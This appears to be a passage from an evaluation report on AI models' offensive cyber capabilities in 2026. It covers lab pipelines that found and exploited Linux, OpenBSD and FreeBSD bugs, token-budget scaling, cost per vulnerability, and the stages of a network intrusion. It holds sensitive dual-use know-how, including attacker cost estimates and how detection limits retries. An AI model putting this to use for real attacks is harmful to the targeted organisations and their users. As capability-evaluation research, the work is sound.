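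XBOW's results don't include the GPT-6 models. Its *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) covers January to July and concentrates on GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview and four others. The official assessments are the better source for GPT-6, and they show another jump in capability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved Zero Energy, a simulated network, in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

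Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of its suites, and the size of the improvement depended heavily on the test. On the real products in FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges. On the ten long scenarios, its average success rate was more than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's 27%. The short tasks alone would have shown only a small improvement. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% on both network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 94% and 85%, which left little room for gains. At avoiding detection, the two models were almost level, at 51% and 52%.

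## Vulnerability pipelines built by AI laboratories and security firms in 2026

In 2026 AI laboratories reported thousands of new vulnerabilities in widely used software. The programs around their models were much simpler than the ones DARPA's finalists used a year earlier, but the laboratories ran them on a very large scale.

Before 2026, people had already found serious bugs using a model alone. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes using OpenAI's o3, with no agent framework or tools, to find an unknown bug in the Linux kernel that an attacker could reach over a network. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory and what each user may do. By 2026 the models were far stronger, and their developers could afford to run them on every important file in a project.

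### One short prompt and a thousand runs

Anthropic's team ran Mythos Preview through Claude Code in a container that held the software and its source code and had no internet access. The model worked alone after receiving the one-paragraph prompt. Carlini and colleagues write that it typically read the code, guessed where a bug might be, and ran the software to test the guess. It could use a debugger or add debugging code. At the end, it either reported that it had found no bug or described the bug it had found, with a demonstration and steps to reproduce it.

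The team gave each copy of the model a different file so that a thousand runs wouldn't keep finding the same few bugs. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 to decide what order to search them in. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and a file that reads data from the internet would get a 5.

A sanitizer could already confirm memory errors, so the final checking agent was most useful for discarding bugs that would affect almost nobody. Human experts then checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed.

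The oldest bug the team reported from this work was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It lets an attacker crash the machine over a network. The code that tracks received data lacks a check, which is normally harmless, and contains a faulty step that normally can't run. An attacker can use the missing check to make the faulty step run, so the model had to work out how the two interact. The model found this bug and several dozen others in about a thousand runs on OpenBSD.

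Another bug had been exploitable in principle for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed heavily. The decoder uses a special number to mark unused positions in a frame. If a frame has an extremely large number of pieces, one of them gets the same number, and the decoder confuses that piece with the unused positions. Ordinary videos never have nearly that many pieces, and a fuzzer that makes small changes to ordinary videos probably wouldn't produce one that does. Carlini and colleagues think this bug would be hard to exploit.

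The team had more success with FreeBSD, a relative of OpenBSD. It added one request to the prompt, for exploits, so that it could report the most severe bugs first. After several hours and hundreds of files, the model returned a complete attack that used a 17-year-old bug to give someone without an account full control of a file server.

The set-up also worked on software without public source code. The model reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled program, and the team then ran the same kind of search on the reconstruction, telling the model to check its findings against the compiled program. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, however, the model found bugs that an attacker could trigger remotely but couldn't turn any of them into a working remote attack. Its successful Linux exploits all started from an existing account on the machine.

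These discoveries are easier to credit to the model than those in DARPA's final, where plain fuzzing could find more than half of the planted bugs. Years of fuzzing had already removed most of the bugs that fuzzers can easily find in a project like FFmpeg, although someone could still have found a few of the remaining ones without the model by writing a new fuzz target.

### The same set-up with weaker models

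Anthropic had used the same scaffold with earlier models, so the scaffold was not what had improved by April 2026. AI Beat's *The Bug Is Probably in This File* reports that Carlini ran Claude Opus 4.6 over the Linux kernel one file at a time and found five confirmed vulnerabilities, one of them 23 years old.

In one of two internal tests comparing Mythos Preview with its predecessors, Anthropic gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at level 1, about 100 at level 2 and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and reached level 5 on ten targets.

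In the second test, the models tried to write exploits for known bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

These differences are between models, as in XBOW's comparison of GPT-5 with its alloy, so they don't measure headroom. They do show that an evaluator could notice the improvement with a single attempt per target, without an elaborate system.

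### OpenAI's Linux kernel pipeline

OpenAI divided the work into more stages. *A thousand fewer paths to root* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a pipeline that searches the Linux kernel for local privilege escalation, which means ways to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber.

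*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes what each group of agents did. Scout agents searched millions of lines of code for parts worth auditing, much as Mythos Preview rated files. Analyst agents read those parts closely and flagged code that looked wrong. Triage agents then started isolated virtual machines (simulated computers) and tried to reproduce each suspected bug in them.

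Exploit agents then tried to use the remaining bugs to gain administrator rights despite the kernel's defences. These attempts tested how dangerous each bug was, so OpenAI did not have to rely on a model's opinion of its severity. Agents also drafted patches, and people reviewed both the findings and the patches before OpenAI sent them to the kernel's maintainers.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the numbers for the October run:

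| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 2,308 | |
| Reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 | 75% |
| Distinct vulnerabilities with a working privilege-escalation exploit | 948 | 55% |

Some of the 584 suspected bugs that dropped out at the first step may be real bugs that the agents failed to trigger. The second percentage, 55%, is also uncertain. OpenAI reduced the agents' 1,169 working exploits to 948 after working out which ones relied on the same flaw. If the 1,724 reproduced bugs include similar duplicates, the agents could exploit more than 55% of the distinct bugs. The agents also produced 291 demonstrations that leak information from the kernel. A leak doesn't give an attacker control by itself, but it can help them get past defences.

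OpenAI tested the system on a standard Linux distribution with its protections on, whereas Irregular weakened the target in its browser test of GPT-6 Astra. Leong writes that the system "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, but the patches it generated were only proposals. Fixes for 61 of the bugs had been merged into the kernel by the end of the ten-day run and analysis.

OpenAI had searched the same kernel with weaker models. In June, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber had flagged hundreds of possible problems and produced 24 privilege-escalation exploits. According to Radar Digital, a July run with GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited 166 distinct vulnerabilities. The October run found 5.7 times as many as the July run, even though the kernel had received three more months of fixes.

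The October run also cost about 2.4 times as much. If the July run had continued to find bugs at the same rate, it would have found roughly 390 on October's budget. That estimate is probably too high for GPT-5.6 Sol, since a search usually finds the easier bugs first. The newer model found more than twice that many, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. However, OpenAI may have improved the pipeline between July and October, which could explain some of the gain.

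### Four ways to find logic bugs

Logic bugs, which sanitizers can't detect, are a good test of how much the older tools still help. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026) compares four methods, and *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the detailed results.

The test used 21 known bugs in four projects, mostly the database SQLite and the image library image-png. In the first and simplest method, agentic code review, an agent reads the code and tests its suspicions. In the second, a model tries to argue step by step that the code is correct, and a gap in the argument may indicate a bug. In the third, a model assists a fuzzer. In the fourth, a model directs a symbolic execution engine, a conventional tool that treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values would make the program reach a given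 point.

Each method got three runs per bug with Claude Mythos 5, and up to 1,000 test inputs per run. The researchers counted a bug as found if any input made the faulty and repaired versions of the program give different results. In half the trials, the model also received the rule the code was supposed to follow. For the photo-sharing site with private albums, such a rule might be that only an album's owner can open it.

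| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when also given the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Model-directed symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

With only 21 bugs, the difference between 11 and 8 could easily be chance, but the gap between the two reading methods and the two tool-based ones is too large to be. Memorised bug reports are also unlikely to explain that gap, because all four methods used the same model. In the symbolic execution test, the model had already spotted 13 of the bugs, but the engine could confirm only two. Anyone who accepted only the confirmed bugs would have greatly underestimated the model.

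The study shows that adding a fuzzer or engine to a strong model can produce worse results than letting the model read the code. It doesn't prove that these tools are useless for logic bugs, since a different team might have built better ones.

Supplying the rule that the code should follow nearly doubled the score of code review. For an evaluator, the decision to supply that rule may therefore matter more than the choice of tools. Real attackers can often find such rules in a project's documentation. In *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI describes teams doing something similar for defence, using Codex to write tests based on each project's specification.

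The researchers also gave nine models the same code-review task without the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models might have memorized more of these bugs in training, so the team tested for this by asking each model about the bugs without showing it the code. Memorization can't explain the results of a separate search, in which the researchers found previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, the Rust compiler, part of the Linux kernel and other software.

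### Copy Fail

One of 2026's best-known Linux vulnerabilities, Copy Fail, was also a logic bug. Xint Code, a tool from Theori, whose RoboDuck came third in DARPA's competition, led to its discovery. According to The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”*, Xint Code had run a language model on the Linux kernel for "about an hour", and the resulting exploit is a short script that works reliably across Linux distributions.

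*AI Finds Nine-Year Linux Kernel Zero-Day* says the bug is in the kernel's cryptographic code and affects distributions shipped since 2017. An attacker must first have an ordinary account on the machine, and can then use the flaw to gain full administrator rights.

An hour is very little time to find a bug this important, but it covers only the scan. It excludes the work of building Xint Code and any expert judgement about where in the kernel to look. Copy Fail is good evidence that a short search can succeed, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens, because it doesn't show how many other hours of scanning found nothing.

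### What the models replaced

The following table compares the two laboratories' pipelines with the competition systems.

| Job | DARPA's finalists, 2025 | Anthropic's scaffold, April 2026 | OpenAI's kernel pipeline, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Static analysers, code changes and models | The model rates each file | Scout agents |
| Finding bugs | Fuzzers and models in parallel | One agent per file | Analyst agents |
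| Proving them | Conventional code runs each input with a sanitizer | The agent runs the software; sanitizers confirm memory errors | Triage agents reproduce them in virtual machines |
| Handling duplicates | Mostly conventional comparison of crashes | Each agent gets a different file | OpenAI compares exploits and the fixes they need |
| Choosing the next step | Mostly fixed program logic | The model | Fixed stages, with agents working inside them |

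The biggest change is that neither 2026 pipeline depends on continuous fuzzing to find bugs, whereas the finalists ran fuzzers throughout. The models also took over much of the planning. Theori had restricted RoboDuck's agents because they were easily sidetracked, while Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a whole project and let it choose its own experiments.

Fuzzing is still in use, but models can now do much of the setup. In *Patch the Planet*, engineers at Trail of Bits, the company behind Buttercup, used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a fuzzing lab with dozens of entry points in less than a day. They estimate that building it by hand would take at least several weeks. The engineers set the goals and refined the prompts, and the system extended the lab using records of which code the fuzzers had reached.

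The 2026 pipelines kept isolation, parallel runs, validation and the removal of duplicates. Validation matters most to people who have to act on the results. OpenAI reports in *Patch the Planet* that even frontier models produced a high volume of false positives, and Trail of Bits checked every security issue by hand before a maintainer saw it. In another part of that project, a pipeline searched other code for mistakes similar to past vulnerabilities, then passed each candidate through judging agents and duplicate checks before an engineer looked at it.

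Security teams disagree about how much control to give AI models. Netskope's *When Mythos Owns The Loop* (2026) describes a move to a simpler setup. The company's researchers first used an OpenAI model inside a scaffold that they controlled. They then let Mythos Preview decide what to examine in Netskope's own software, and had a second copy of the model verify each proof on clean machines.

The slides *automating linux kernel analysis* (Open Source Summit North America, 2026) describe a team that, unlike the previous one, decided not to let the model run the process. Its simple interactive agent found a real kernel bug and proposed a patch almost identical to one that somebody had just posted. But the agent did not reproduce bugs or test its patches, so the team built a fixed program that used the model as one constrained part. A tracing tool checked that each test input reached the right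 code and didn't merely cause some crash. Both teams wanted independent evidence for each bug.

More elaborate methods can still be worthwhile when the goal is a guarantee. A formal proof can rule out whole classes of bugs, which a search can't do even when it finds none. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers used Claude to write formal proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work uncovered bugs that people had missed for years.

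### Could an evaluator copy these pipelines?

Anthropic's scaffold is barely an engineered system. It has a general coding agent, a container, a few short prompts and a loop over a list of files. Many evaluation harnesses already include most of these parts, except the loop. OpenAI's kernel pipeline fits the term better because it needs virtual machines, separate groups of agents and a way to compare exploits, but it has far fewer components than Artiphishell, which has 53.

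If simple pipelines are close to the best feasible system for a strong model, the "better system" part of the headroom formula is small for finding bugs, and most of the remaining headroom would come from the number of runs. The evidence for this is incomplete because neither laboratory has published a run of the same model in a much heavier system on the same targets. *getting llms drunk to find remote linux kernel oob writes* describes a "grossly overengineered" team of agents that found more than 20 catalogued vulnerabilities, including two in the same part of the Linux kernel as Heelan's, but a simple scaffold might have found all of them or only a few.

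Models can also miss flaws that they would find with a better prompt. At WorkOS, which makes login software for businesses, a security reviewer and a model working together found a serious flaw. Models given only a general request to look for problems in the same code missed it. The company then rewrote its prompt until frontier models found the flaw fairly reliably. But WorkOS tuned the prompt on that same flaw, which weakens the evidence, because the final prompt might do no better than the original on a different one.

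The code would be the easy part for an evaluator to copy. The evaluator would need experts to check the findings and would have to report hundreds of dangerous bugs to maintainers. Testing on an old version of the software avoids some of this work, but newer models may have been trained on descriptions of its bugs. The result would be a count of bugs rather than a share, but a count is enough to compare two models on the same version of the kernel with the same budget, which is roughly what OpenAI did between July and October.

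An attacker has fewer of these problems because they need only one working bug. AI Beat (2026) points out that Carlini's earlier kernel search used a simple script and a commercially available model. The developers' restrictions on their strongest models are therefore a bigger obstacle to copying these pipelines than the engineering is.

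## Budgets and the cost of each vulnerability

The laboratories' 2026 pipelines were simple but ran at a scale that evaluators rarely attempt, so their success may owe more to money than to engineering. An evaluator can spend more by letting each attempt run longer or by making more attempts.

### Longer attempts

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to pay for long attempts. Models lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added cost without improving results. AISI's March 2026 article *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this had changed. AISI and Irregular each gave models much larger budgets than usual on some of their private hacking tasks, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both used compaction or something similar. All the models did better with larger budgets,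 and those released in November 2025 gained more than older ones.

In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, reaching 55% would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

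*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) includes AISI's hacking results in a wider study and gives the number of tasks as 71, so the 8% solved only between 10 million and 50 million tokens is about six tasks. All ten models in the hacking data were still improving at the 50 million limit, so even those scores are probably too low. The budgets count what a model reads as well as what it writes, which suggests that rereading the history uses a large part of the 50 million.

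### How the budget changes the time horizon

AISI estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rates and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. That length is a human expert's time, and the model itself may need far more or far less. (The March article uses 50% instead of 80%, which gives a longer horizon for the same model.)

AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. The best models' horizon is about 2 hours with that cap and about 14 hours with 50 million tokens. One recent model's horizon went from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

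The cap matters this much because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each task with the time a skilled person would take. Across hacking and software tasks, the tokens grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an evaluator may think a task is too hard for a model when the model only ran out of tokens.

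The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. The suite has no tasks that long, so AISI has to extend the curve beyond its data. The direction of the change is much better supported than its exact size.

The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget, for example, they would double about every 2.9 months at the higher one. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

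### Where extra budget does nothing

Hacking seems to benefit unusually from long attempts. McFadyen and colleagues also ran six models on five benchmarks outside security, using the same simple agent. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, raising the budget from the usual 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points, though the researchers used only 12 of the problems.

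The researchers think the difference may depend on whether a model can use the extra tokens to search, revise and check its work. An agent attacking the photo server can see whether its exploit crashed the program or returned the flag, and can try something else. An agent giving medical advice gets no such signal. Without feedback, more than 90% of attempts on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model kept submitting nearly the same answer, so a higher token limit would not have changed them.

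Scores on a benchmark can also stop improving because its usual budget is already large. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, where models change real software projects. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. An evaluator who tests only the largest budgets could wrongly conclude that budget doesn't matter for such tasks.

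### One long attempt or ten short ones

A fixed budget can be used for one long attempt or split among several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that used the whole budget with ten that each used a tenth of it, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. At the largest budgets they tested, ten short attempts did better on average on all five benchmarks. The success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but rose less on tasks that require working inside a computer system, such as TerminalBench (66% to 72%) and SWE-Bench Pro (67% to 70%).

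On those two benchmarks, splitting the budget helped only near the top of the budget range. On TerminalBench, ten attempts began to outperform one at a total of between 5 million and 10 million tokens, or 0.5 million to 1 million per attempt. With smaller budgets, the short attempts ended before the model got far enough to succeed. Newer models also gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

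The researchers did not run this comparison on the hacking tasks. Those tasks resemble TerminalBench more than an exam, because the agent works at a command line and builds on its earlier steps. It therefore probably makes sense to make each attempt long enough before adding more attempts. If a task needs at least 30 million tokens, a thousand attempts of 1 million tokens each will all fail.

### Cost per success

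A higher limit on each attempt finds more solutions but also wastes more money on failures. Irregular proposed cost per success as a way to weigh the two:

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{cost of all attempts}}{\text{number of successful attempts}}$$

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts on the photo server and tries three different spending limits. These figures are invented:

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
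|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $100 | $50 |
| $5 | 40 | $420 | $10.50 |
| $20 | 45 | $1,295 | $29 |

With a budget of $1 per attempt, nearly every attempt stops before the model can finish its exploit. At $5, the successful attempts cost $3 each on average, and the 60 failures cost $5 each. At $20, five more attempts succeed, but the 55 failures now cost $20 each. Many of these went wrong early, and the extra money only lets the model continue with the wrong approach. As the budget grows, the cost per success therefore falls and then rises. AISI and Irregular both found this U-shaped curve on their difficult challenges.

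AISI suggests using the lowest point of the curve to choose a budget. This is good advice for estimating the cost of an attack, because an attacker who can start again would rather abandon an attempt at $5 than pay up to $20 for it. It is riskier for deciding when to stop testing. If the five late successes came from a task that the model never solves in a short attempt, an evaluator who stopped at $5 would report that the model can't solve it.

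### What each vulnerability cost

A reported cost means little without knowing what it covers and what it is divided by. The table gives both for the main cases.

| Work | Spending counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow tasks, 50 million token limit | Model use | Runs, successful or not | About $10 on average, always under $60 |
| Irregular's tasks, 1,000 turns | Model use | Runs, successful or not | Under $1 for easier tasks, near $100 for a few hard ones |
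| DARPA's final | Computing and models, $359,000 | 54 planted bugs that at least one system found | About $6,600 |
| DARPA's final | Models only, $82,000 | The same 54 bugs | About $1,500 |
| OpenBSD search | Under $20,000 | About 1,000 runs | Under $20 |
| OpenBSD search | Under $20,000 | "Several dozen" findings, taken as 36 to 60 | At most about $330 to $560 |
| OpenAI's kernel pipeline | Model use, $1.2 million | 948 distinct bugs with a working exploit | About $1,280 |
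| OpenAI's kernel pipeline | Model use, $1.2 million | 1,724 bugs reproduced | About $700 |

DARPA's own figure, about $152 per "task success" in Carney's slides, is much lower than any of the competition costs in the table. The slides define a success as a proof of vulnerability, a patch, a report assessment or a bundle. They don't include the number of successes, which would be about 2,360 if DARPA divided the full $359,000, or about 540 if it divided only the $82,000 for models.

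The competition's records don't show whether DARPA counted about 540 successes or about 2,360. Zhang and colleagues report 203 correct proofs, 99 correct patches, 91 correct bundles and roughly 40 correct report assessments, or about 430 in all, which is closer to 540. But their count of proofs leaves out duplicates, and Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single bug. If DARPA counted duplicates as successes, its total could easily have reached 2,360. Either way, $152 is not the cost of finding a vulnerability, because a bug that several teams found, patched and bundled could count as a success a dozen times.

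The $6,600 per bug covers more than finding it, because it includes the cost of writing patches and of seven systems searching the same code. It also counts only the planted bugs, although the systems found about 25 real ones too. It leaves out the nearly $16 million that went into developing the systems, which would raise the cost to about $300,000 per planted bug. An attacker who downloads the finished code doesn't have to pay for its development, so the lower figure is more relevant to what they would spend now.

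The cost per kernel vulnerability also depends on which flaws are counted. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives roughly $1,280 per vulnerability, which matches the total divided by 948. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public. If that means a third of the 948, the cost per remaining flaw was about $1,900. The July run with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $3,000 per exploited flaw, so by the $1,280 figure the cost fell by more than half in three months.

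An attacker who needs only one exploit may have to spend more than $1,280, because the scout and analyst agents have to search a lot of code before there is a bug to exploit. But the attacker can also avoid some of the expense, since OpenAI's $1.2 million appears to include the cost of generating patches.

Most of these totals leave out human labour, which can easily cost more than the models. When Zhang and colleagues tested simple patching agents on the planted bugs, model use cost $119.53 for Claude Code and $221.69 for MultiRetrieval. Experts spent a person-week per agent checking the patches. Claude Code's model use came to less than $4 per correct patch, but an organisation that had to pay the experts would spend much more.

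The bugs also differ too much to rank the systems in the table by value for money. The competition required crashes, OpenAI's pipeline had to gain administrator rights, and the OpenBSD findings range from minor flaws to one that lets an attacker crash machines over a network.

### A thousand cheap runs

A run in Anthropic's OpenBSD search cost under $20, and a run in AISI's evaluation cost about $10. The number of runs differed far more, since AISI usually makes five or ten attempts at a task and Anthropic's team made about a thousand on OpenBSD.

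By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is $1 - (1 - p)^n$.

If each run has a 0.5% chance of finding a serious bug, and costs $20, the numbers are:

| Runs | Chance of at least one success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | $200 |
| 100 | 39% | $2,000 |
| 1,000 | 99% | $20,000 |

Suppose each attempt to find a vulnerability costs $20 and succeeds 0.5% of the time. An evaluator who makes ten attempts will most likely see no successes, while someone who makes a thousand with the same model, prompt and tools will almost certainly get at least one. The average cost per success is $4,000, which many criminals could afford.

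The cost of the one successful run is a very poor guide to the cost of finding a vulnerability. The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search cost up to 400 times as much, although it also produced the other findings.

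A low success rate is easier to detect across a whole suite than on one task. If a model has a 0.5% chance of success per attempt on 100 similar tasks and the evaluator makes five attempts at each, the expected number of successes is 2.5. The average score would be 0.5%, which looks like failure in a summary but could matter a lot to someone with $20,000 to spend.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by the same model often aren't. Suppose half of all targets contain a bug that the model finds 1% of the time, and the other half contain only bugs that it never finds, because it analyzes that kind of code incorrectly. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but a thousand runs on a randomly chosen target succeed only about half the time, rather than the 99% that the formula predicts. Giving each run a different file, as Anthropic's team did, reduces this problem.

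The formula also assumes that someone can recognise the successful run. Suppose 0.5% of runs find a real bug, and a validator wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. A thousand runs then produce about five real bugs and ten false ones, so two out of three accepted reports are wrong. An evaluator could read every report from ten runs, but at a thousand runs a good validator matters as much as the model. Sanitizers are very good validators for memory errors, which is one reason large searches have concentrated on those errors.

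### What more money can't buy

Some headroom requires almost no design work. AISI raised the horizon from 2 hours to 14 by letting the same kind of simple agent use 20 times as many tokens. Attempts this long need compaction, but it is easy to add, and McFadyen and colleagues used the standard version in Inspect, AISI's own evaluation software. The improvement belongs almost entirely to the "larger budget" term in the headroom formula.

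This part of the headroom is also cheap to measure. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model. A thousand attempts at each task would cost about $710,000, so an evaluator would have to reserve that many attempts for the few tasks where a single success would change the assessment. Ten such tasks would cost $100,000.

Money helped much less in DARPA's final. The seven teams together could spend $945,000 but used only 38% of it, and no team used up its computing budget or its model budget. The teams that spent more on models mostly finished higher, but this may be partly because a system that crashes also stops spending. A larger budget would not have fixed Lacrosse's scheduler or BugBuster's patch submissions.

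Fuzzing that Zhang and colleagues ran afterwards shows that some of the missed bugs would have cost little to find. Their three runs used 8,906 core-hours in total. At an assumed five cents per core-hour, that is about $450 for 34 bugs, or $13 each. The researchers knew which fuzz targets led to planted bugs, so a real search would have cost more. The finalists could still have afforded many times as much fuzzing, but they lacked a system that could keep it running on every project.

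More runs also can't make up for a step that the model almost never manages. Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times without producing a working remote attack. If 3,000 of those scans were independent attempts at a remote attack, the chance of success per scan was probably below 0.1%. It could be zero, in which case only a better model or a different method would help. OpenAI's results don't show whether dividing the work among agents would have produced a remote attack, because its pipeline targeted local attacks, which Mythos Preview could already produce with the simple scaffold.

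## From finding bugs to exploiting them and breaking into networks

Most of the results so far concern the early part of an attack. DARPA's finalists had to crash programs, XBOW's agents exploit single flaws in websites, and OpenAI's kernel pipeline started from an ordinary account on the machine. Stealing a company's files takes more work, much of it on other people's computers.

### The stages of an intrusion

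Suppose a photo-sharing company's web server runs the photo program with the caption bug. An attacker already has a picture that crashes the program, and wants a confidential file on another computer in the company's network.

The attacker first has to turn the crash into control of the program. They can try thousands of variations on a private copy and check whether each one makes the program run a harmless command. The exploit must also defeat built-in protections, such as randomized memory addresses or a sandbox. The attacker can test this on the private copy too, by turning on the protections the company is likely to use.

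Initial access means using the exploit on the company's real server. The server may run a different version of the program, and a failed attempt may crash it and prompt an administrator to investigate. Many attackers skip the exploit and log in with a stolen password.

The web server probably doesn't hold the file, so the attacker has to move through the network by finding other computers, passwords and permissions. The attacker can't find the route by reading source code, because the route depends on how the company set up its accounts and what its staff left exposed. A login attempt clearly succeeds or fails, but the attacker has no similar test for whether a given computer will help them reach the file.

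The attacker also has to stay unnoticed. This is the hardest thing to check, because a security team that has spotted an intruder may watch quietly before it reacts. Finally, the attacker has to reach the goal. It is easy to confirm that a named file has arrived, but harder to know whether it is the right version.

| Stage | Automatic check of success | Free retries | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
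| Crash | Yes, a sanitizer | Yes | Yes, for open-source software |
| Control of the program | Yes, a harmless test command | Yes | Yes, for open-source software |
| Built-in protections | Yes, the same test with protections on | Yes, on a copy | Often |
| Initial access | Yes, the server responds | Only if nobody is watching | For the software, but not for its settings |
| Movement through the network | For single steps, but not for the overall direction | Only if nobody is watching | Rarely |
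| Staying unnoticed | No | No | No, detection rules are usually secret |
| Reaching the goal | Depends on the goal | Limited | Rarely |

### Where better bug-finding should help

The large searches of 2026 relied on all three conditions in the table: automatic checking of results, no limit on failed attempts, and access to the code. The same conditions hold for taking control of an open-source program and defeating its protections, so a team that can search for bugs at scale should be able to search for exploits the same way.

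Retries are the biggest difference on a live network. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt has a probability $d$ of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out. If the attacker keeps trying, the chance of succeeding before that happens is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

On a private copy, where $d$ is zero, an attacker who can pay for enough attempts eventually succeeds however small $p$ is, as in the example of a thousand $20 runs, each with a 0.5% chance of success. On a watched network where each failure has a 5% chance of alerting defenders, the same attacker has only a 9% chance of succeeding before defenders are alerted, and paying for more attempts doesn't raise it. An attacker who succeeds on half of attempts has a 95% chance.

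Two things weaken this argument. First, the attacker can rehearse on their own copy of the software, failing a thousand times before developing an exploit that works the first time on the real server, so better bug-finding should help with initial access wherever the target runs common software. Second, an attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can try many of them. With a 9% chance at each of 100 companies, the attacker would expect to get into nine. This doesn't help a spy agency that wants one particular company's designs.

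### From crashes to exploits

DARPA's final provides no direct evidence about exploits, because a crash was enough to score. The best evidence on turning bugs into exploits is OpenAI's kernel run, in which more than half of the reproduced bugs led to a working exploit. That rate applies to one target and one kind of attack, gaining administrator rights from an ordinary account. All three conditions also held in that run, since the agents had the kernel's source code, as many virtual machines as they needed and a simple test of success.

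The rate of turning bugs into exploits is lower elsewhere. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, the hardest of three exploit-writing tests that OpenAI used. Mythos Preview's scans of the Linux kernel produced no working remote attack. The kernel run's conversion rate therefore may not apply to other bugs, such as the thousands that other pipelines have found in libraries and applications.

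### AISI's simulated networks

AISI has published results on three cyber ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one of them, The Last Ones, as a company network with about 20 computers in four subnets (sections of a network with limited connections between them). The model starts with access to the network, and the attack has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI planted the vulnerabilities that connect one step to the next.

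Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs physical machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete the attack. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

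The later version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Models were still getting further as they approached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects a higher limit would have helped.

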